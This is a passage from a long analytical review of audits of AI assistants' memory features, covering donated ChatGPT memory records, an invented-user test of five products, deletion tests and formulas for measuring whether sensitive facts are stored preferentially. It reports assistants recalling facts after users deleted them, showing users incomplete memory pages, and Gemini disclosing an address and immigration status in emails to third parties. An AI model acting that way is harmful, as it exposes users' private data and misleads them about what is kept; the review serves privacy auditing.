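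Garimella writes that people mentioned in another user's memory records can't request deletion either. That is probably too strong in the EU, where the GDPR protects any identifiable person, not only account holders. But it is close to true in practice, because they would first have to find out that the entry existed and whose account it was in.

An auditor can limit the harm to privacy by replacing other people's names before storing anything and by rewriting examples before publishing them. Zaman and Hoque printed only examples in which a model had swapped ages, cities and hospitals for invented ones. Garimella's post, by contrast, quotes an entry listing one user's six medicines, most with doses, which a relative might well recognise.

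### What ChatGPT recorded about 65 heavy users

Zannettou analysed data from 80 of the Prolific donors, mostly men and mostly from the United States and Europe. Of these, 65 had memory entries. The 2,050 entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so roughly one message in eleven led to an entry. The rate across all conversations must be lower, since this count excludes conversations that produced no entries.

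The keyword search for requests found only 84, or 4%, and 40 of the 65 users had never made one.

GPT-4o classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's closed list of sensitive subjects. Among users, 91% had at least one entry with personal data and 54% had at least one with special-category data. Health was the most common sensitive subject, appearing in 61% of the special-category entries (about 92 entries, or 4.5% of the total), although OpenAI said it steered ChatGPT away from saving such details unless users asked.

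The labels behind these percentages are not very reliable. Two people labelled 100 English entries using the same definitions as the model, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. The model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time, averaged over the two labels. If the published rates were right, a labeller that never flagged anything would have scored over 80%.

An auditor can't correct the rates either, because Zannettou doesn't give the model's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the 74% agreement held for personal data alone. The true share of entries with personal data would be 2% if every disagreement was a false alarm, and 54% if every one was a miss. The true share is surely well inside that range, but 28% is only a rough estimate of it.

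Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22% of all exchanges in the full donation, so ChatGPT had a good deal of it to record. Even if the 28% figure is accurate, it therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is more likely to record personal data than other information.

Zannettou's best-known finding is probably that 52% of entries contain "psychological insights", meaning at least one of the seven kinds of mental state. The published percentages for each kind are shares of those entries only. The table also gives them as shares of all 2,050 entries.

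| Mental state | Entries | Share of entries with any mental state | Share of all entries | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 781 | 73% | 38% | 97% |
| Intention | 168 | 16% | 8.2% | 68% |
| Emotion | 153 | 14% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Belief | 112 | 11% | 5.5% | 43% |
| Knowledge | 76 | 7% | 3.7% | 52% |
| Percept | 74 | 7% | 3.6% | 34% |
| Non-literal communication | 19 | 2% | 0.9% | 20% |

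Most of the 52% of entries that contain a mental state contain a desire, a label that covers any preference or goal. Only about 14% of all entries contain some other mental state and no desire. Emotions and beliefs, which matter more for this audit, appear in 7.5% and 5.5% of entries, respectively.

Those two labels still don't isolate vulnerabilities or persuadable beliefs. One entry labeled as an emotion describes a user who sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family, but an entry about a user who finds that marijuana helps them slow down is labeled as a percept. To find persuadable beliefs, someone would have to reread at least the 112 belief entries and apply the narrower definition.

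The model agreed with people on 93% of the mental-state labels, but this isn't necessarily a better result than 74%, because agreement is naturally high on labels as rare as belief. The 93% is also an average across categories, so it doesn't show how many beliefs the model missed.

The counts don't establish Zannettou's conclusion that ChatGPT "disproportionately" stores lasting facts, such as desires and intentions, rather than passing ones, such as emotions. Nearly every request to ChatGPT implies a desire, so desires might dominate even if the memory writer chose messages at random.

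### Whether the entries match what users said

Zannettou also tested grounding, which is how far an entry follows from what the user said. On average, about 84% of the words in an entry appear somewhere in the user's history. The abstract reports this as 84% of entries being "directly grounded in user context". Over two years of chats, most ordinary words turn up somewhere, so "User dislikes their sister" could score highly if the user had once typed "dislikes" about olives and "sister" about a birthday present. When an entry is compared only with the message that triggered it, the figure falls to 47%.

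The comparison is also partly circular, because the "full history" includes earlier memory entries. If ChatGPT wrote something false about a user and later repeated it, the first entry would count as support for the second.

The five-point scale, from directly stated to unsupported, is more useful. Given the full history, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of entries directly or in different words. Another 14% were reasonable inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. That is about 185 entries, or nearly three for each user with a memory. Two people checked 50 of these ratings, ten at each level, and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

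Some of the 9% are probably not inventions, because the model had no access to uploaded files or ChatGPT's own suggestions. One user, probably writing fiction, asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting. ChatGPT recorded that this person was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The user had never typed that, but the record may accurately reflect ChatGPT's own suggestion.

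A memory entry can be grounded in what the user said, and so do well on any test of accuracy, but still be very sensitive. One woman told ChatGPT her age, that her BMI put her in the obese range although she'd call herself overweight, and that she wasn't very active. She described constant hunger, frequent urination and burning feet, gave a high blood-sugar reading, and asked whether she might have diabetes. The entry recorded all these details but left out her question.

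Entries can also become less accurate as they get older. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, citing an entry about a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. This seems plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a count of how often it happens. A model had also rewritten those examples for privacy, so a reader can't tell whether "persistent" was the user's word or ChatGPT's.

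### Garimella's larger and rougher count

Garimella's audit covers 12,112 entries from 766 users, about 16 each. He used GPT-5 to label every entry on nine points, such as whether it contained personal data, financial details or information about other people, and then to read each user's entries together. The work took a few hours with coding assistants and cost less than $10. Garimella calls the post a first pass and warns that the results "may not be fully correct". He spot-checked some entries but reports no systematic comparison with human labels.

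About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works, such as liking bullet points. Locations appeared in 4.2%, family details in 3.7%, and jobs or other economic facts in 5.8%.

Only 84 entries (0.7%), from 46 users, were "highly sensitive". These entries covered mental-health crises, addiction, trauma, domestic violence, immigration status, financial distress and signs that the user was a child. They included 23 medical records. One entry recorded that a user thought they might have antisocial personality disorder, and another described missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing a home. Six concerned passwords, though most of these described how a user's login system worked without revealing anything secret.

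GPT-5 flagged only 84 of the 12,112 entries, so false alarms can't have affected more than 0.7% of the total. One person could read all 84 in an afternoon. Missed entries are harder to rule out, because nobody has reported checking a sample of the other 12,028.

The 0.7% also looks very low next to Zannettou's 7% for special-category data, but the two studies had different donors and used different definitions. Zannettou's label covers any information about health, while Garimella's group seems to include only the most serious or detailed cases. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many entries record a vulnerability.

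Combining entries adds another risk. An employer, a home city and a pregnant wife's first name reveal little separately, but together they may be enough to identify someone. Among the 577 users with at least three entries, GPT-5 rated 83% as at medium risk of identification and 13 people as at high risk.

For the same 577 users, GPT-5 also looked for signs that they relied on ChatGPT.

| Kind of help | Users whose entries show reliance | Share of 577 |
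|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 78 | 13.5% |
| Medical advice | 64 | 11.1% |
| Relationship advice | 60 | 10.4% |
| Mental-health support | 46 | 8.0% |
| Parenting decisions | 46 | 8.0% |
| Legal advice | 11 | 1.9% |

These figures are the closest either audit comes to counting persuadable beliefs. A manipulator could learn what someone worries about and whose advice they trust from an entry showing that they follow ChatGPT's advice on debt. The criterion was stricter for mental health, where GPT-5 had to judge that the user was dependent on ChatGPT and was using it in place of therapy.

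They are also the figures that most need a human check. A model that reads "User is looking for ways to manage anxiety" could easily mistake an ordinary question for dependence, and Garimella gives no examples of the entries behind the table. An auditor who required each entry to contain words about trust or reliance might get much smaller numbers. The percentages also exclude 189 users with only one or two entries. If none of them relied on ChatGPT for medical advice, the share of users who did would fall from 11.1% to 8.4%.

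The figures also don't show that ChatGPT favors reliance when it selects what to record. In the survey by Karnam and colleagues, 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice. They were different people in different countries, and using advice isn't the same as relying on it, but a system that didn't favor reliance would still encounter plenty of it. Garimella expects the conversations to contain more reliance than the entries do.

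Zaman and Hoque grouped the entries in the same donation by conversation and report health disclosures in 41% of the 7,051 groups. But 82% of the groups have a risk score of 1, which the study uses for text with no personal health data. At least 1,600 groups are therefore labeled both as health disclosures and as free of health data. Most of the supposed disclosures were ages, genders and jobs, and a figure of 18% or less fits the risk scores better.

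They also write that ChatGPT's memory "disproportionately retains" high-risk material, but high-risk content made up nearly the same share of conversations (3.62%) as of the groups of entries (3.63%). This comparison doesn't support the claim, though it is too crude to settle the question.

### How many entries users asked for

Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6% of entries, compared with Zannettou's 4%. The difference is probably due to the method, because GPT-5 seems to have judged the text of the entry, and "User's mother has dementia" reads the same whether or not the user had typed "remember that".

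Zaman and Hoque searched the users' messages instead. They used trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for typing errors by accepting any phrase at least 80% similar to a trigger. They chose that threshold after manually reviewing 200 messages, because a lower one caused ordinary questions to be counted as requests. They found requests behind 4.64% of the groups.

Zaman and Hoque's multilingual search, run on different donors' data, gave nearly the same result, which partly answers the worry that Zannettou's English keywords missed requests in other languages. Both searches would still miss requests with no trigger phrase, but Zaman and Hoque's would have had to miss more than nine requests in ten for users to have asked for most of the entries. The finding that most entries are unrequested therefore seems reliable, though the exact share is uncertain.

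### Heavy users and old entries

The Prolific donors averaged about 460 ChatGPT conversations each. The median in the donation that Garimella used was 60, so more than half of those donors would have been ineligible for the Prolific study. People who talk more give the memory writer more chances to record sensitive details, so Zannettou's finding that 54% of users had special-category data in memory probably overstates the share among ordinary users. Percentages of entries, rather than of users, depend less directly on how much people talk, but they could still differ if heavy users confide more.

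Both groups had also agreed to give strangers their chat history for money. Someone who had told ChatGPT about a crime or an affair could have declined, or deleted those chats first. This biases the data the other way, towards too few sensitive entries, and an auditor can't measure the bias from either donation.

All the entries date from before March 2026, and some could be from 2024. Neither audit breaks its results down by year or by model, although ChatGPT's exports record when each message was written and which model was in use. If newer models are more careful about health, for example, the pooled figures would not show it. An auditor who still has the data could check this quite easily.

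The records cover only part of ChatGPT's memory, even for the period they span. A search for bio calls finds the saved memories, which OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote only during a conversation, but not the profile that dreaming had been building since April 2025.

### What an export can still show

Since June 2026 OpenAI has been moving users to a memory system that relies on dreaming, which doesn't make the calls during a chat that the tracing method depends on. In early December 2026, OpenAI's export page described a ZIP file with the user's chat history and "other relevant account data", but didn't mention memory. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* gives a fuller list for university accounts, with conversations, files and metadata, but no memory file. When Zaman and Hoque looked in September 2026, ChatGPT's export no longer contained memory entries as far as they could tell.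 They also found no memory field in their exports from Claude or Gemini.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has removed the old calls from all new exports or left them in conversations from 2024 and 2025. Anyone with an export from before the change can test this by requesting a new one from the same account, which takes up to seven days, and searching both for "model set context updated". If the old calls are still there, researchers can keep adding to the historical record with exports from new donors. Some users can also switch back to the list of saved memories, and an auditor could check whether new calls appear in their exports, though users who switch back are unlikely to be typical.

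For the new system, a donor could export their chats and copy the memory summary on the same day. The auditor could then check each statement in the summary against everything the donor had typed, which would be a fair test of grounding. Tracing a statement back to specific chats would be much harder, because one like "User is adjusting to living alone" might draw on five conversations, with no record of which of them mattered. Copying the summary every week would at least narrow down when a statement appeared.

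Auditors can't reliably tell from the summary what ChatGPT has left out of its memory. If a divorce is missing from the page, ChatGPT may have ignored it, or may remember it without displaying it. Donors can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, though its answer may be inaccurate. They can also save the "Sources" that sometimes appear under a reply and link to past chats that shaped the reply. OpenAI warns that this list can be incomplete too.

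A formal request might produce more, because Article 15 covers the personal data a company processes whether or not its export button includes them. A synthesised description of a user's life is hard to classify as anything but personal data, and users in the EU could ask for it specifically through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. The donors in both audits exported their data before the new system arrived, so the audits can't show how OpenAI would respond.

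## Auditing products with invented users

An auditor who can't get memory records from real users can invent a user by opening a test account and telling the assistant made-up facts in ordinary-looking conversations. The auditor knows everything the account has said, so they can check later which facts the assistant kept. This test needs only a chat window, so it works on several products, whereas Zannettou depended on traces that ChatGPT left in its users' exports.

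In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran this test in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companionship app. The study covers about 3,800 chat sessions, all concerning just two invented people. In 3,168 of the sessions, the team was questioning the assistants.

### Two people with 83 facts each

The team gave each person 83 attributes in 11 categories. Some are harmless, such as a favourite food or a graduation date. Others include blood type, credit score, immigration status, a divorce, heavy drinking and an eating disorder.

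If an invented user were called John and liked pizza, an assistant could guess both facts without remembering them. The team therefore had a language model produce rare but plausible values, and favoured unusual combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness. They used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to measure how unlikely each value was. For items such as social security numbers, they generated 100 random values in the right format and picked from the most unlikely.

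A language model then wrote about 13 conversations per person, playing both the user and the assistant. Each conversation ran for 10 to 14 turns and covered a single category, with two conversations each for demographics and events. The user asked for help with a common task, such as an email or a budget, and revealed the facts along the way. The team added typos and unfinished sentences to some messages. No message asked the assistant to remember anything, so whatever it stored, it stored without being asked.

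A script typed the messages into each product's website, because the versions that companies offer to programmers don't include long-term memory. Someone still had to log in by hand and get past the CAPTCHAs.

The team started with nine products. They dropped Meta AI and Perplexity when those products lost their memory features during the study, and Mistral's assistant because free users could send only about 25 messages a day. They also dropped Grok because it blocked automated use, which prevents this kind of audit whatever a company's reason for doing it.

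### What the assistants recalled

To separate saved memory from old conversations, the team deleted each account's chat history and kept its memory. They then checked for the 83 facts by reading the product's memory page, if it had one, asking a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and asking about each attribute in turn. A fact counted as stored if it turned up in any of these checks.

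| Product | Found by any check | On the memory page | General question | Attribute questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

Replika's 59.0% follows from the published average of 48.9% for the five products. All the percentages are shares of 83, although the two people had 83 facts each, so a fact seems to have counted if the assistant recalled it for either person.

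ChatGPT stored every fact about finances, personal history, life events, sensitive events, preferences and harmful behaviour. It also stored 91% of the health facts, 86% of the family facts and 75% of the location facts. These categories are small, and the location figure is three facts out of four. Claude stored the least overall, but it kept every financial fact and no identifiers, such as names and phone numbers. Gemini kept none of the sensitive events. Judging whether any of these assistants favours vulnerabilities requires selection ratios, which need a separate calculation.

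In a second set of tests, pasted text containing words like "remember" raised the storage rate in four of the five products. The largest increase was in Copilot, from 39.8% to 65.1%.

### Facts missing from the memory page

On average, attribute questions recovered 21.2 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page showed. Much of that gap comes from Copilot and Gemini, which displayed no entries. For the other three products, the average gap is 13.6 points.

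Gemini's empty page isn't very surprising. Google says the list there is for information that users type in or ask Gemini to save, and the invented users did neither.

Microsoft tells Copilot users to check its memory by asking, "What do you know about me?" In the audit, almost the same general question recovered 15 facts, while questions about specific attributes recovered 29. A user who followed Microsoft's advice might therefore see only about half of what Copilot could recall.

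The 21.2-point average also leaves out mismatches because it compares only totals. Claude's gap was zero, with 21 facts on the memory page and 21 from attribute questions, but the three checks together found 26, so they can't all have found the same ones. A more direct measure is the number of facts that came up in answers but never on the memory page, calculated by subtracting the facts on the page from the facts found by any check. That number was 34 for ChatGPT, 33 for Copilot, 28 for Gemini, 17 for Replika and 5 for Claude. The average is about 23 facts, or 28% of the 83.

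Jarin and colleagues also used the accounts with pasted text to test whether facts from memory would appear in emails to a third party. They tested only Gemini, because it was the only one of the five products that would complete tasks such as sending an email on its own. Across the emails, Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and an immigration status, although the conversations that produced the emails didn't mention these facts. The researchers deleted nothing beforehand, so Gemini still had its chat history, and the test can't show whether the facts came from saved notes or old conversations.

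### What survived deletion

The team next deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the share of answers to attribute questions that disclosed the right fact. These shares are lower than the ones above, where one right answer was enough for a fact to count.

| Product | Saved memory kept | After full deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 8.3 points |
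| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 13 points |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.0 point |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 10.3 points |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 9.5 points |

After full deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed that one user had ulcerative colitis and that a user had obtained an H-1B visa, a US permit for skilled workers. Copilot still disclosed names, a diet and a job promotion. Replika disclosed mental-health facts in about 69% of tests. The team explains how it deleted memory from the other four products but gives no such explanation for Replika.

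Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion isn't fully effective in any of the five products. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, but much weaker for Claude. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and matched human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample, and a 1% error rate could account for Claude's 0.6%. But in the accounts with pasted text, Claude still answered 5.0% of attribute questions after deletion, and Gemini answered 7.9%. Those figures are harder to attribute to judging errors, though some of the answers could be lucky guesses.

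In Copilot's ordinary accounts, deletion made almost no difference, but in the accounts with pasted text, the share of right answers fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. If Copilot's delete button didn't work, recall should have stayed high in both. It seems more likely that one deletion failed or took longer than 48 hours, but there were too few accounts to tell how often that happens.

Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the team repeated the steps they had already used to delete the chats. Recall still fell from 10.3% to zero. The delay before the second check may explain this, if Gemini was still clearing out old chats during the first. Since recall fell by about ten points with no change in the deletion steps, a difference of eight or ten points in another product could have the same cause.

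### Whether recall shows a write decision

ChatGPT answered 26.7% of the questions with its saved memory empty, so it may not have stored the full 80.7% attributed to it. Some of its earlier answers could have come from at least three other places.

The product could have guessed some facts correctly. The team chose unusual values, which makes a lucky guess unlikely for ulcerative colitis, but some attributes, such as gender and marital status, have few possible values. The study reports no control accounts that never mentioned the facts, so there is no measured rate of lucky guesses to subtract from the results.

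It could also have used old chats that OpenAI hadn't finished deleting, since OpenAI warns that deletion can take time to take full effect. When a user turns off references to chat history, the company schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The audit deleted chats rather than changing that setting, but it waited only 48 hours. Averaged across products, the assistants answered 27.5% of attribute questions with everything kept and 23.8% with the chats deleted. Either the chats had contributed little, or much of what they contained was still available.

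Background synthesis could also explain it. The team emptied ChatGPT's list of saved memories, but ChatGPT had also been building a profile of its users from their chats, and clearing the list may not have cleared that profile. The new version of this system was due to reach free accounts in the weeks after OpenAI's June announcement, which would have been during the audit. Facts kept this way would still result from write decisions, but the list wouldn't record those decisions.

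Answering from old chats requires almost no decision about what to save, and guessing requires none. The drop after deletion is therefore a more cautious measure of what the saved memory contributed, though it could be too low because ChatGPT might have had the same fact in two places. The drop was 8.3 points for ChatGPT, 9.5 for Claude and 10.3 for Gemini, so ChatGPT's large lead disappears on this measure. The audit shows that ChatGPT recalled the most, which matters to its users, but not that its memory writer chose to save the most.

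The "at least once" rule also makes the totals look high. ChatGPT disclosed 71.1% of the facts at least once in reply to an attribute question, but only 35.0% of its answers were right. With two people and three rounds of questions, each fact seems to have had six chances. An assistant that guessed correctly 5% of the time, independently on each try, would have about a 26% chance of getting a given fact right at least once in six tries.

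But the rule exists because an assistant doesn't always reveal what it has stored. Copilot said it didn't know one user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to a different prompt. An auditor who asked only once could have recorded that fact as not stored. It would be better to report both the share of facts recalled at least once and the share of answers that were right.

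Asking the questions can also change the result. If an assistant correctly answers "Do you remember my credit score?", the score is now in a new chat, where the assistant may find it the next time. This effect could accumulate over thousands of questions.

### Products that changed during the audit

Deleting the chats but keeping the memory affects products differently. Gemini's automatic memory draws on past chats, so there should have been little left to recall once the team deleted them. Gemini's 33.7% is therefore a poor guide to how much it can recall about someone who never deletes anything. Free accounts began to get this feature in February, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), and Google renamed it "memory" in *Make the switch*.

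Claude had a similar complication. According to Syracuse University, free users got memory in March 2026, as a running summary of their chats. Anthropic says deleted chats drop out of that summary within 24 hours, but Claude's memory page still showed a quarter of the facts after the team had deleted the chats. The team may have looked before the summary updated, or the accounts may already have had the newer design, a list of topics whose entries survive when chats are deleted. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported in August that users had been seeing the new list for a few weeks.

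The audit's figures for Claude are also out of date. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the opt-in setting for sensitive topics, such as health and beliefs, to 25 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds race, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas" to the examples. Neither mentions income or credit scores, and Claude stored every financial fact in the audit. Repeating the test would show whether it still does.

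All the accounts were free. OpenAI has given free ChatGPT users a lighter version of memory than paying users, so paid accounts could well recall more.

### Two people and crowded conversations

Two people are too few for a reliable average. If the share of facts that an assistant stores varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over two users would have a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 2 points for 30 users. The 83 facts don't make up for this, because they came up in only about 13 conversations. If the assistant saved one conversation about money, it may have saved all the financial facts together.

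Those conversations were also unusually dense. Someone with 11 things to say about their health would rarely say them all in one chat about a single task. They might mention their sleep in April and a new medicine in June, while asking about something else. Packing the facts together could make the assistant more likely to save them, because health is a theme of the conversation, or less likely, if its memory depends on what comes up repeatedly over several weeks. The study can't distinguish these effects because nearly every category had a single conversation.

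The unusual values could make the audit overstate how often assistants store ordinary facts. A rare illness in a 22-year-old is harder to guess than hay fever, but an assistant may also be more likely to store it.

The method also finds only what the auditor thought to plant. If an assistant heard about a divorce and wrote "User may need emotional support", that inference would match none of the 83 attributes. The list includes some traits, such as fear of death and agreeableness, but not trusting the assistant over a doctor or buying whenever a discount is about to expire. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether assistants remember what makes a user easy to persuade.

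### A stronger version

The most useful addition would be control accounts that never mention the facts. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) applies the same idea to an open model, Google's Gemma 3. Ramesh added a memory component he could edit, then removed the stored data belonging to one exchange. The edited model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than a model he had only instructed to forget. However, a test could still distinguish the edited memory from memory that had never stored the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced other parts of the memory. Outsiders can't edit or rebuild ChatGPT's memory this way, but they can open a second account and leave the exchange out.

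An audit of one product could work like this:

1. Invent 30 people with 40 facts each. Make half the facts sensitive and half ordinary, and match the halves for how unusual they are. Include some doubts and signs of trust in the assistant.
2. Open two accounts for each person. Mention 20 of the facts in one account and the other 20 in the other, choosing at random. Later, ask both accounts about all 40, so that each serves as the control for the other.
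3. Spread the conversations over several weeks. Randomly assign each fact to come up once, three times or ten times, sometimes as the subject of the chat and sometimes in passing.
4. Check each account 1, 7, 30 and 60 days after the last conversation. Copy the memory page first, then ask about each fact once.
5. After the 60-day check, delete everything from a random half of the pairs. Check all the accounts again 2 and 35 days later.

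This comes to 14,400 questions, a little more than the roughly 12,400 turns per product in FORGETMENOT's question sessions. Opening 60 accounts and logging in to them by hand would probably be harder than asking the questions. An auditor with less time should cut the number of facts before the number of people.

The auditor's questions should change the assistant's memory as little as possible. According to OpenAI, if the auditor chooses the personalised version of a temporary chat at the start, ChatGPT can use existing memories without creating or updating any. For a product without such a mode, the auditor could open extra accounts and ask questions in each one on only one date.

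The control accounts make it possible to correct for guessing. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer for 35% of the facts an account has mentioned and for 5% of those it hasn't. The 35% includes facts that the assistant recalled and lucky guesses about the rest:

observed = recalled + (1 − recalled) × guess rate

Solving for the share recalled gives:

recalled = (observed − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

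In this example the answer is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32%. The auditor should calculate it separately for each kind of fact, since a marital status is much easier to guess than a street address. The correction assumes that an assistant guesses equally often in both accounts. This may be false if the facts mentioned in one account offer clues to the facts left out of it. For example, someone who has mentioned an H-1B visa is probably not a US citizen. Closely related facts should therefore go to the same account.

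The dates help separate the possible sources. If a fact first appears on the memory page on day 30, with no mention since before day 1, a background process probably added it. If recall is still high 2 days after deletion but drops to the guess rate by day 35, the company was slow to delete. If recall is still well above the guess rate on day 35, the product has kept the information somewhere its delete controls didn't reach. The accounts where nothing was deleted show how much recall fades without deletion.

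## Measuring whether vulnerabilities are recorded preferentially

ChatGPT recalled every financial fact that Jarin and colleagues had told it about two invented users. It may record financial facts preferentially, or it may remember most of what people tell it. To distinguish these possibilities, an auditor needs the selection ratio, which compares the share of sensitive statements that the memory writer recorded with the share of other statements it recorded.

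A ratio of 1 means the writer has no preference, a ratio above 1 means it favours sensitive statements, and a ratio below 1 means it avoids them.

Suppose Daniel has cancer and makes 1,000 statements to an assistant, 500 of them on sensitive subjects (his illness, his fears or his medical bills). The writer records 30 of those 500 (6%) and 70 of the other 500 (14%). The ratio of the two rates is 6/14, or 0.43, so the writer was less than half as likely to record a sensitive statement as any other. Anyone who opened Daniel's store would probably still suspect the assistant of favoring sensitive statements, because they make up 30 of its 100 entries.

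An auditor who can't trace entries back to statements can still calculate the ratio from two percentages. Let p be the share of statements that are sensitive and s the share of entries that are. If the writer records a fraction a of the sensitive statements and a fraction b of the others, then N statements produce N × p × a sensitive entries and N × (1 − p) × b other entries. Dividing the first by the second gives:

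s / (1 − s) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

The selection ratio is a / b, so:

selection ratio = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

For Daniel, that is (0.3 / 0.7) ÷ (0.5 / 0.5), which is again 0.43.

The formula's result depends on the estimate of p. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Zannettou and colleagues) found personal data in 28% of ChatGPT's memory entries. Karnam and colleagues found it in 22% of the exchanges in the full donation and in 35% of the conversations. Setting p to 22% gives a ratio of 1.4, and setting it to 35% gives 0.7. The 35% is the wrong figure to use, because even a long conversation counts as containing personal data if a single message does. The 22% is closer to the right one, but it covers 300 donors instead of the 80 whose memory entries were studied, and it includes chats from before ChatGPT had a memory. The labelling model was also right only 79% of the time.

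Ratios are most useful for comparing writers that keep different amounts. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tested four memory systems that developers can add to software. Mem0 kept 36.5% of the pieces of information it received, and LangMem kept 74.5%, so LangMem could record twice as many sensitive statements as Mem0 without favouring them. However, a writer that keeps 74.5% of ordinary statements can't have a ratio above 1.34, because it can't record more than 100% of the sensitive ones. Auditors should publish both recording rates along with the ratio.

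### An imitation of ChatGPT's memory writer

Dash and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to supply the missing half of the comparison. They had open language models imitate ChatGPT's memory writer and write entries for messages that ChatGPT had not recorded. One version was fine-tuned on about 87 real examples from five users, and the other had ten examples in its instructions. Two researchers rated about 78% of the fine-tuned version's entries, and 84% of the other's, as very similar to the real ones.

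The imitations wrote an entry for every message, so their output roughly shows what ChatGPT's memory would contain if it recorded everything. The implied ratios in this table come from the formula above.

| | Real entries | Imitation with ten examples | Fine-tuned imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 35% | 31.6% |
| Implied selection ratio | | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Any mental state | 52% | 59.1% | 55.4% |
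| Implied selection ratio | | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The choice of messages makes this experiment a poor test of preference. It was meant to estimate how much more sensitive information ChatGPT would hold if it recorded every message. All four ratios are below 1, which looks like mild avoidance, but Dash and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

The study started with 22,971 messages and used GPT-4o to mark the ones that contained personal data. It then dropped 8,137 messages that had no personal data and had not led to an entry. This left the 2,050 messages behind real entries and 12,784 others that GPT-4o had marked as containing personal data. After some of the 2,050 went into the training set, about 13,600 messages remained for the test, and 94% of them contained personal data that ChatGPT hadn't recorded. Almost any memory system would seem to avoid personal data when tested on this pool.

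Adding the 8,137 dropped messages back gives an estimate of the effect. The imitation with ten examples wrote about 4,760 entries with personal data (35% of 13,600). If it had written none for the dropped messages, the share would have been 4,760 out of about 21,740, or 22%, and the selection ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 0.72. For the fine-tuned version, the ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 0.84. Both ratios would therefore have been above 1, which would suggest a preference instead of the apparent avoidance.

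That isn't good evidence of a preference either, because GPT-4o's labels are unreliable and it must have missed personal data in some of the dropped messages. If one in six of the dropped messages would have led to an entry with personal data, the first ratio would return to 1. For the fine-tuned version, the share would have to be a little over one in five.

The correction does not work for mental states. A message such as "I want to learn the guitar" contains a desire but no personal data, so the dropped messages could have held very few mental states or a great many. The ratio for the imitation with ten examples could therefore be anywhere from 0.37 to 1.8.

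### Conversations that ChatGPT left alone

All 22,971 messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had written at least one entry. This restriction can completely hide a preference for recording sensitive messages. For example, an assistant might have 1,000 conversations of ten messages each, including 100 about health in which every message counts as sensitive. If it writes one entry in each of 60 health conversations and each of 180 others, it records 6% of the sensitive messages and 2% of the others, so the true ratio is 3. Within the conversations that have an entry, however, it records 10% of both kinds, so the measured ratio is 1.

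Discarding the conversations without an entry leaves 60 health conversations, with 600 messages and 60 entries, and 180 other conversations, with 1,800 messages and 180 entries. The writer now seems to have recorded 10% of the messages in each group, so the ratio is 1. A writer that avoided health would also get a ratio of 1, because the health conversations it ignored would have been discarded. The bias in the donated data can't be this extreme, since ChatGPT wrote nearly two entries per conversation and could still choose between messages within a conversation.

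The conversations in the experiment were unusual. They averaged almost 22 user messages, compared with 6 in the full donation. At least 56% of their messages contained personal data, compared with the 22% that Karnam and colleagues found across all conversations. ChatGPT may be more likely to write an entry when people disclose more. But a long conversation also gives it more opportunities to write one. The 65 donors with entries may also be unusually open people, and the two studies may have given GPT-4o different instructions.

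The imitation's instructions probably added to the apparent avoidance. They described the model as "a highly precise data privacy analyst" and required it to list the personal data in each message along with the memory entry. That role could well lead the model to put more personal data into its entries than ChatGPT would. The model was also given only examples that led to an entry, so it could not learn from them when ChatGPT saves nothing.

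Whoever holds the donated chats could get a better answer without any imitation by comparing the 2,050 messages that led to entries with a random sample of, say, 4,000 messages from all conversations held while memory was on. They would label both sets for vulnerabilities and personal data, using the same instructions, and put the two shares into the formula.

### Ratios from the invented-user audit

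Jarin and colleagues knew everything their accounts had said, so p does not have to be estimated to interpret their results. The percentages in their appendix imply the number of facts in each category: 10 identifiers, 13 demographic facts, 11 about health, 8 about money, 8 about harmful behaviour, 7 about family, 7 about personal history, 6 about life events, 5 about preferences, 4 about location and 4 about sensitive events. The categories closest to vulnerabilities are health, money, harmful behaviour and sensitive events, which contain 31 facts in total.

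The study gives enough detail to calculate these ratios for the accounts that never used words like "remember". Each 95% interval treats every fact as an independent trial.

| Product and comparison | Sensitive facts recorded | Other facts recorded | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
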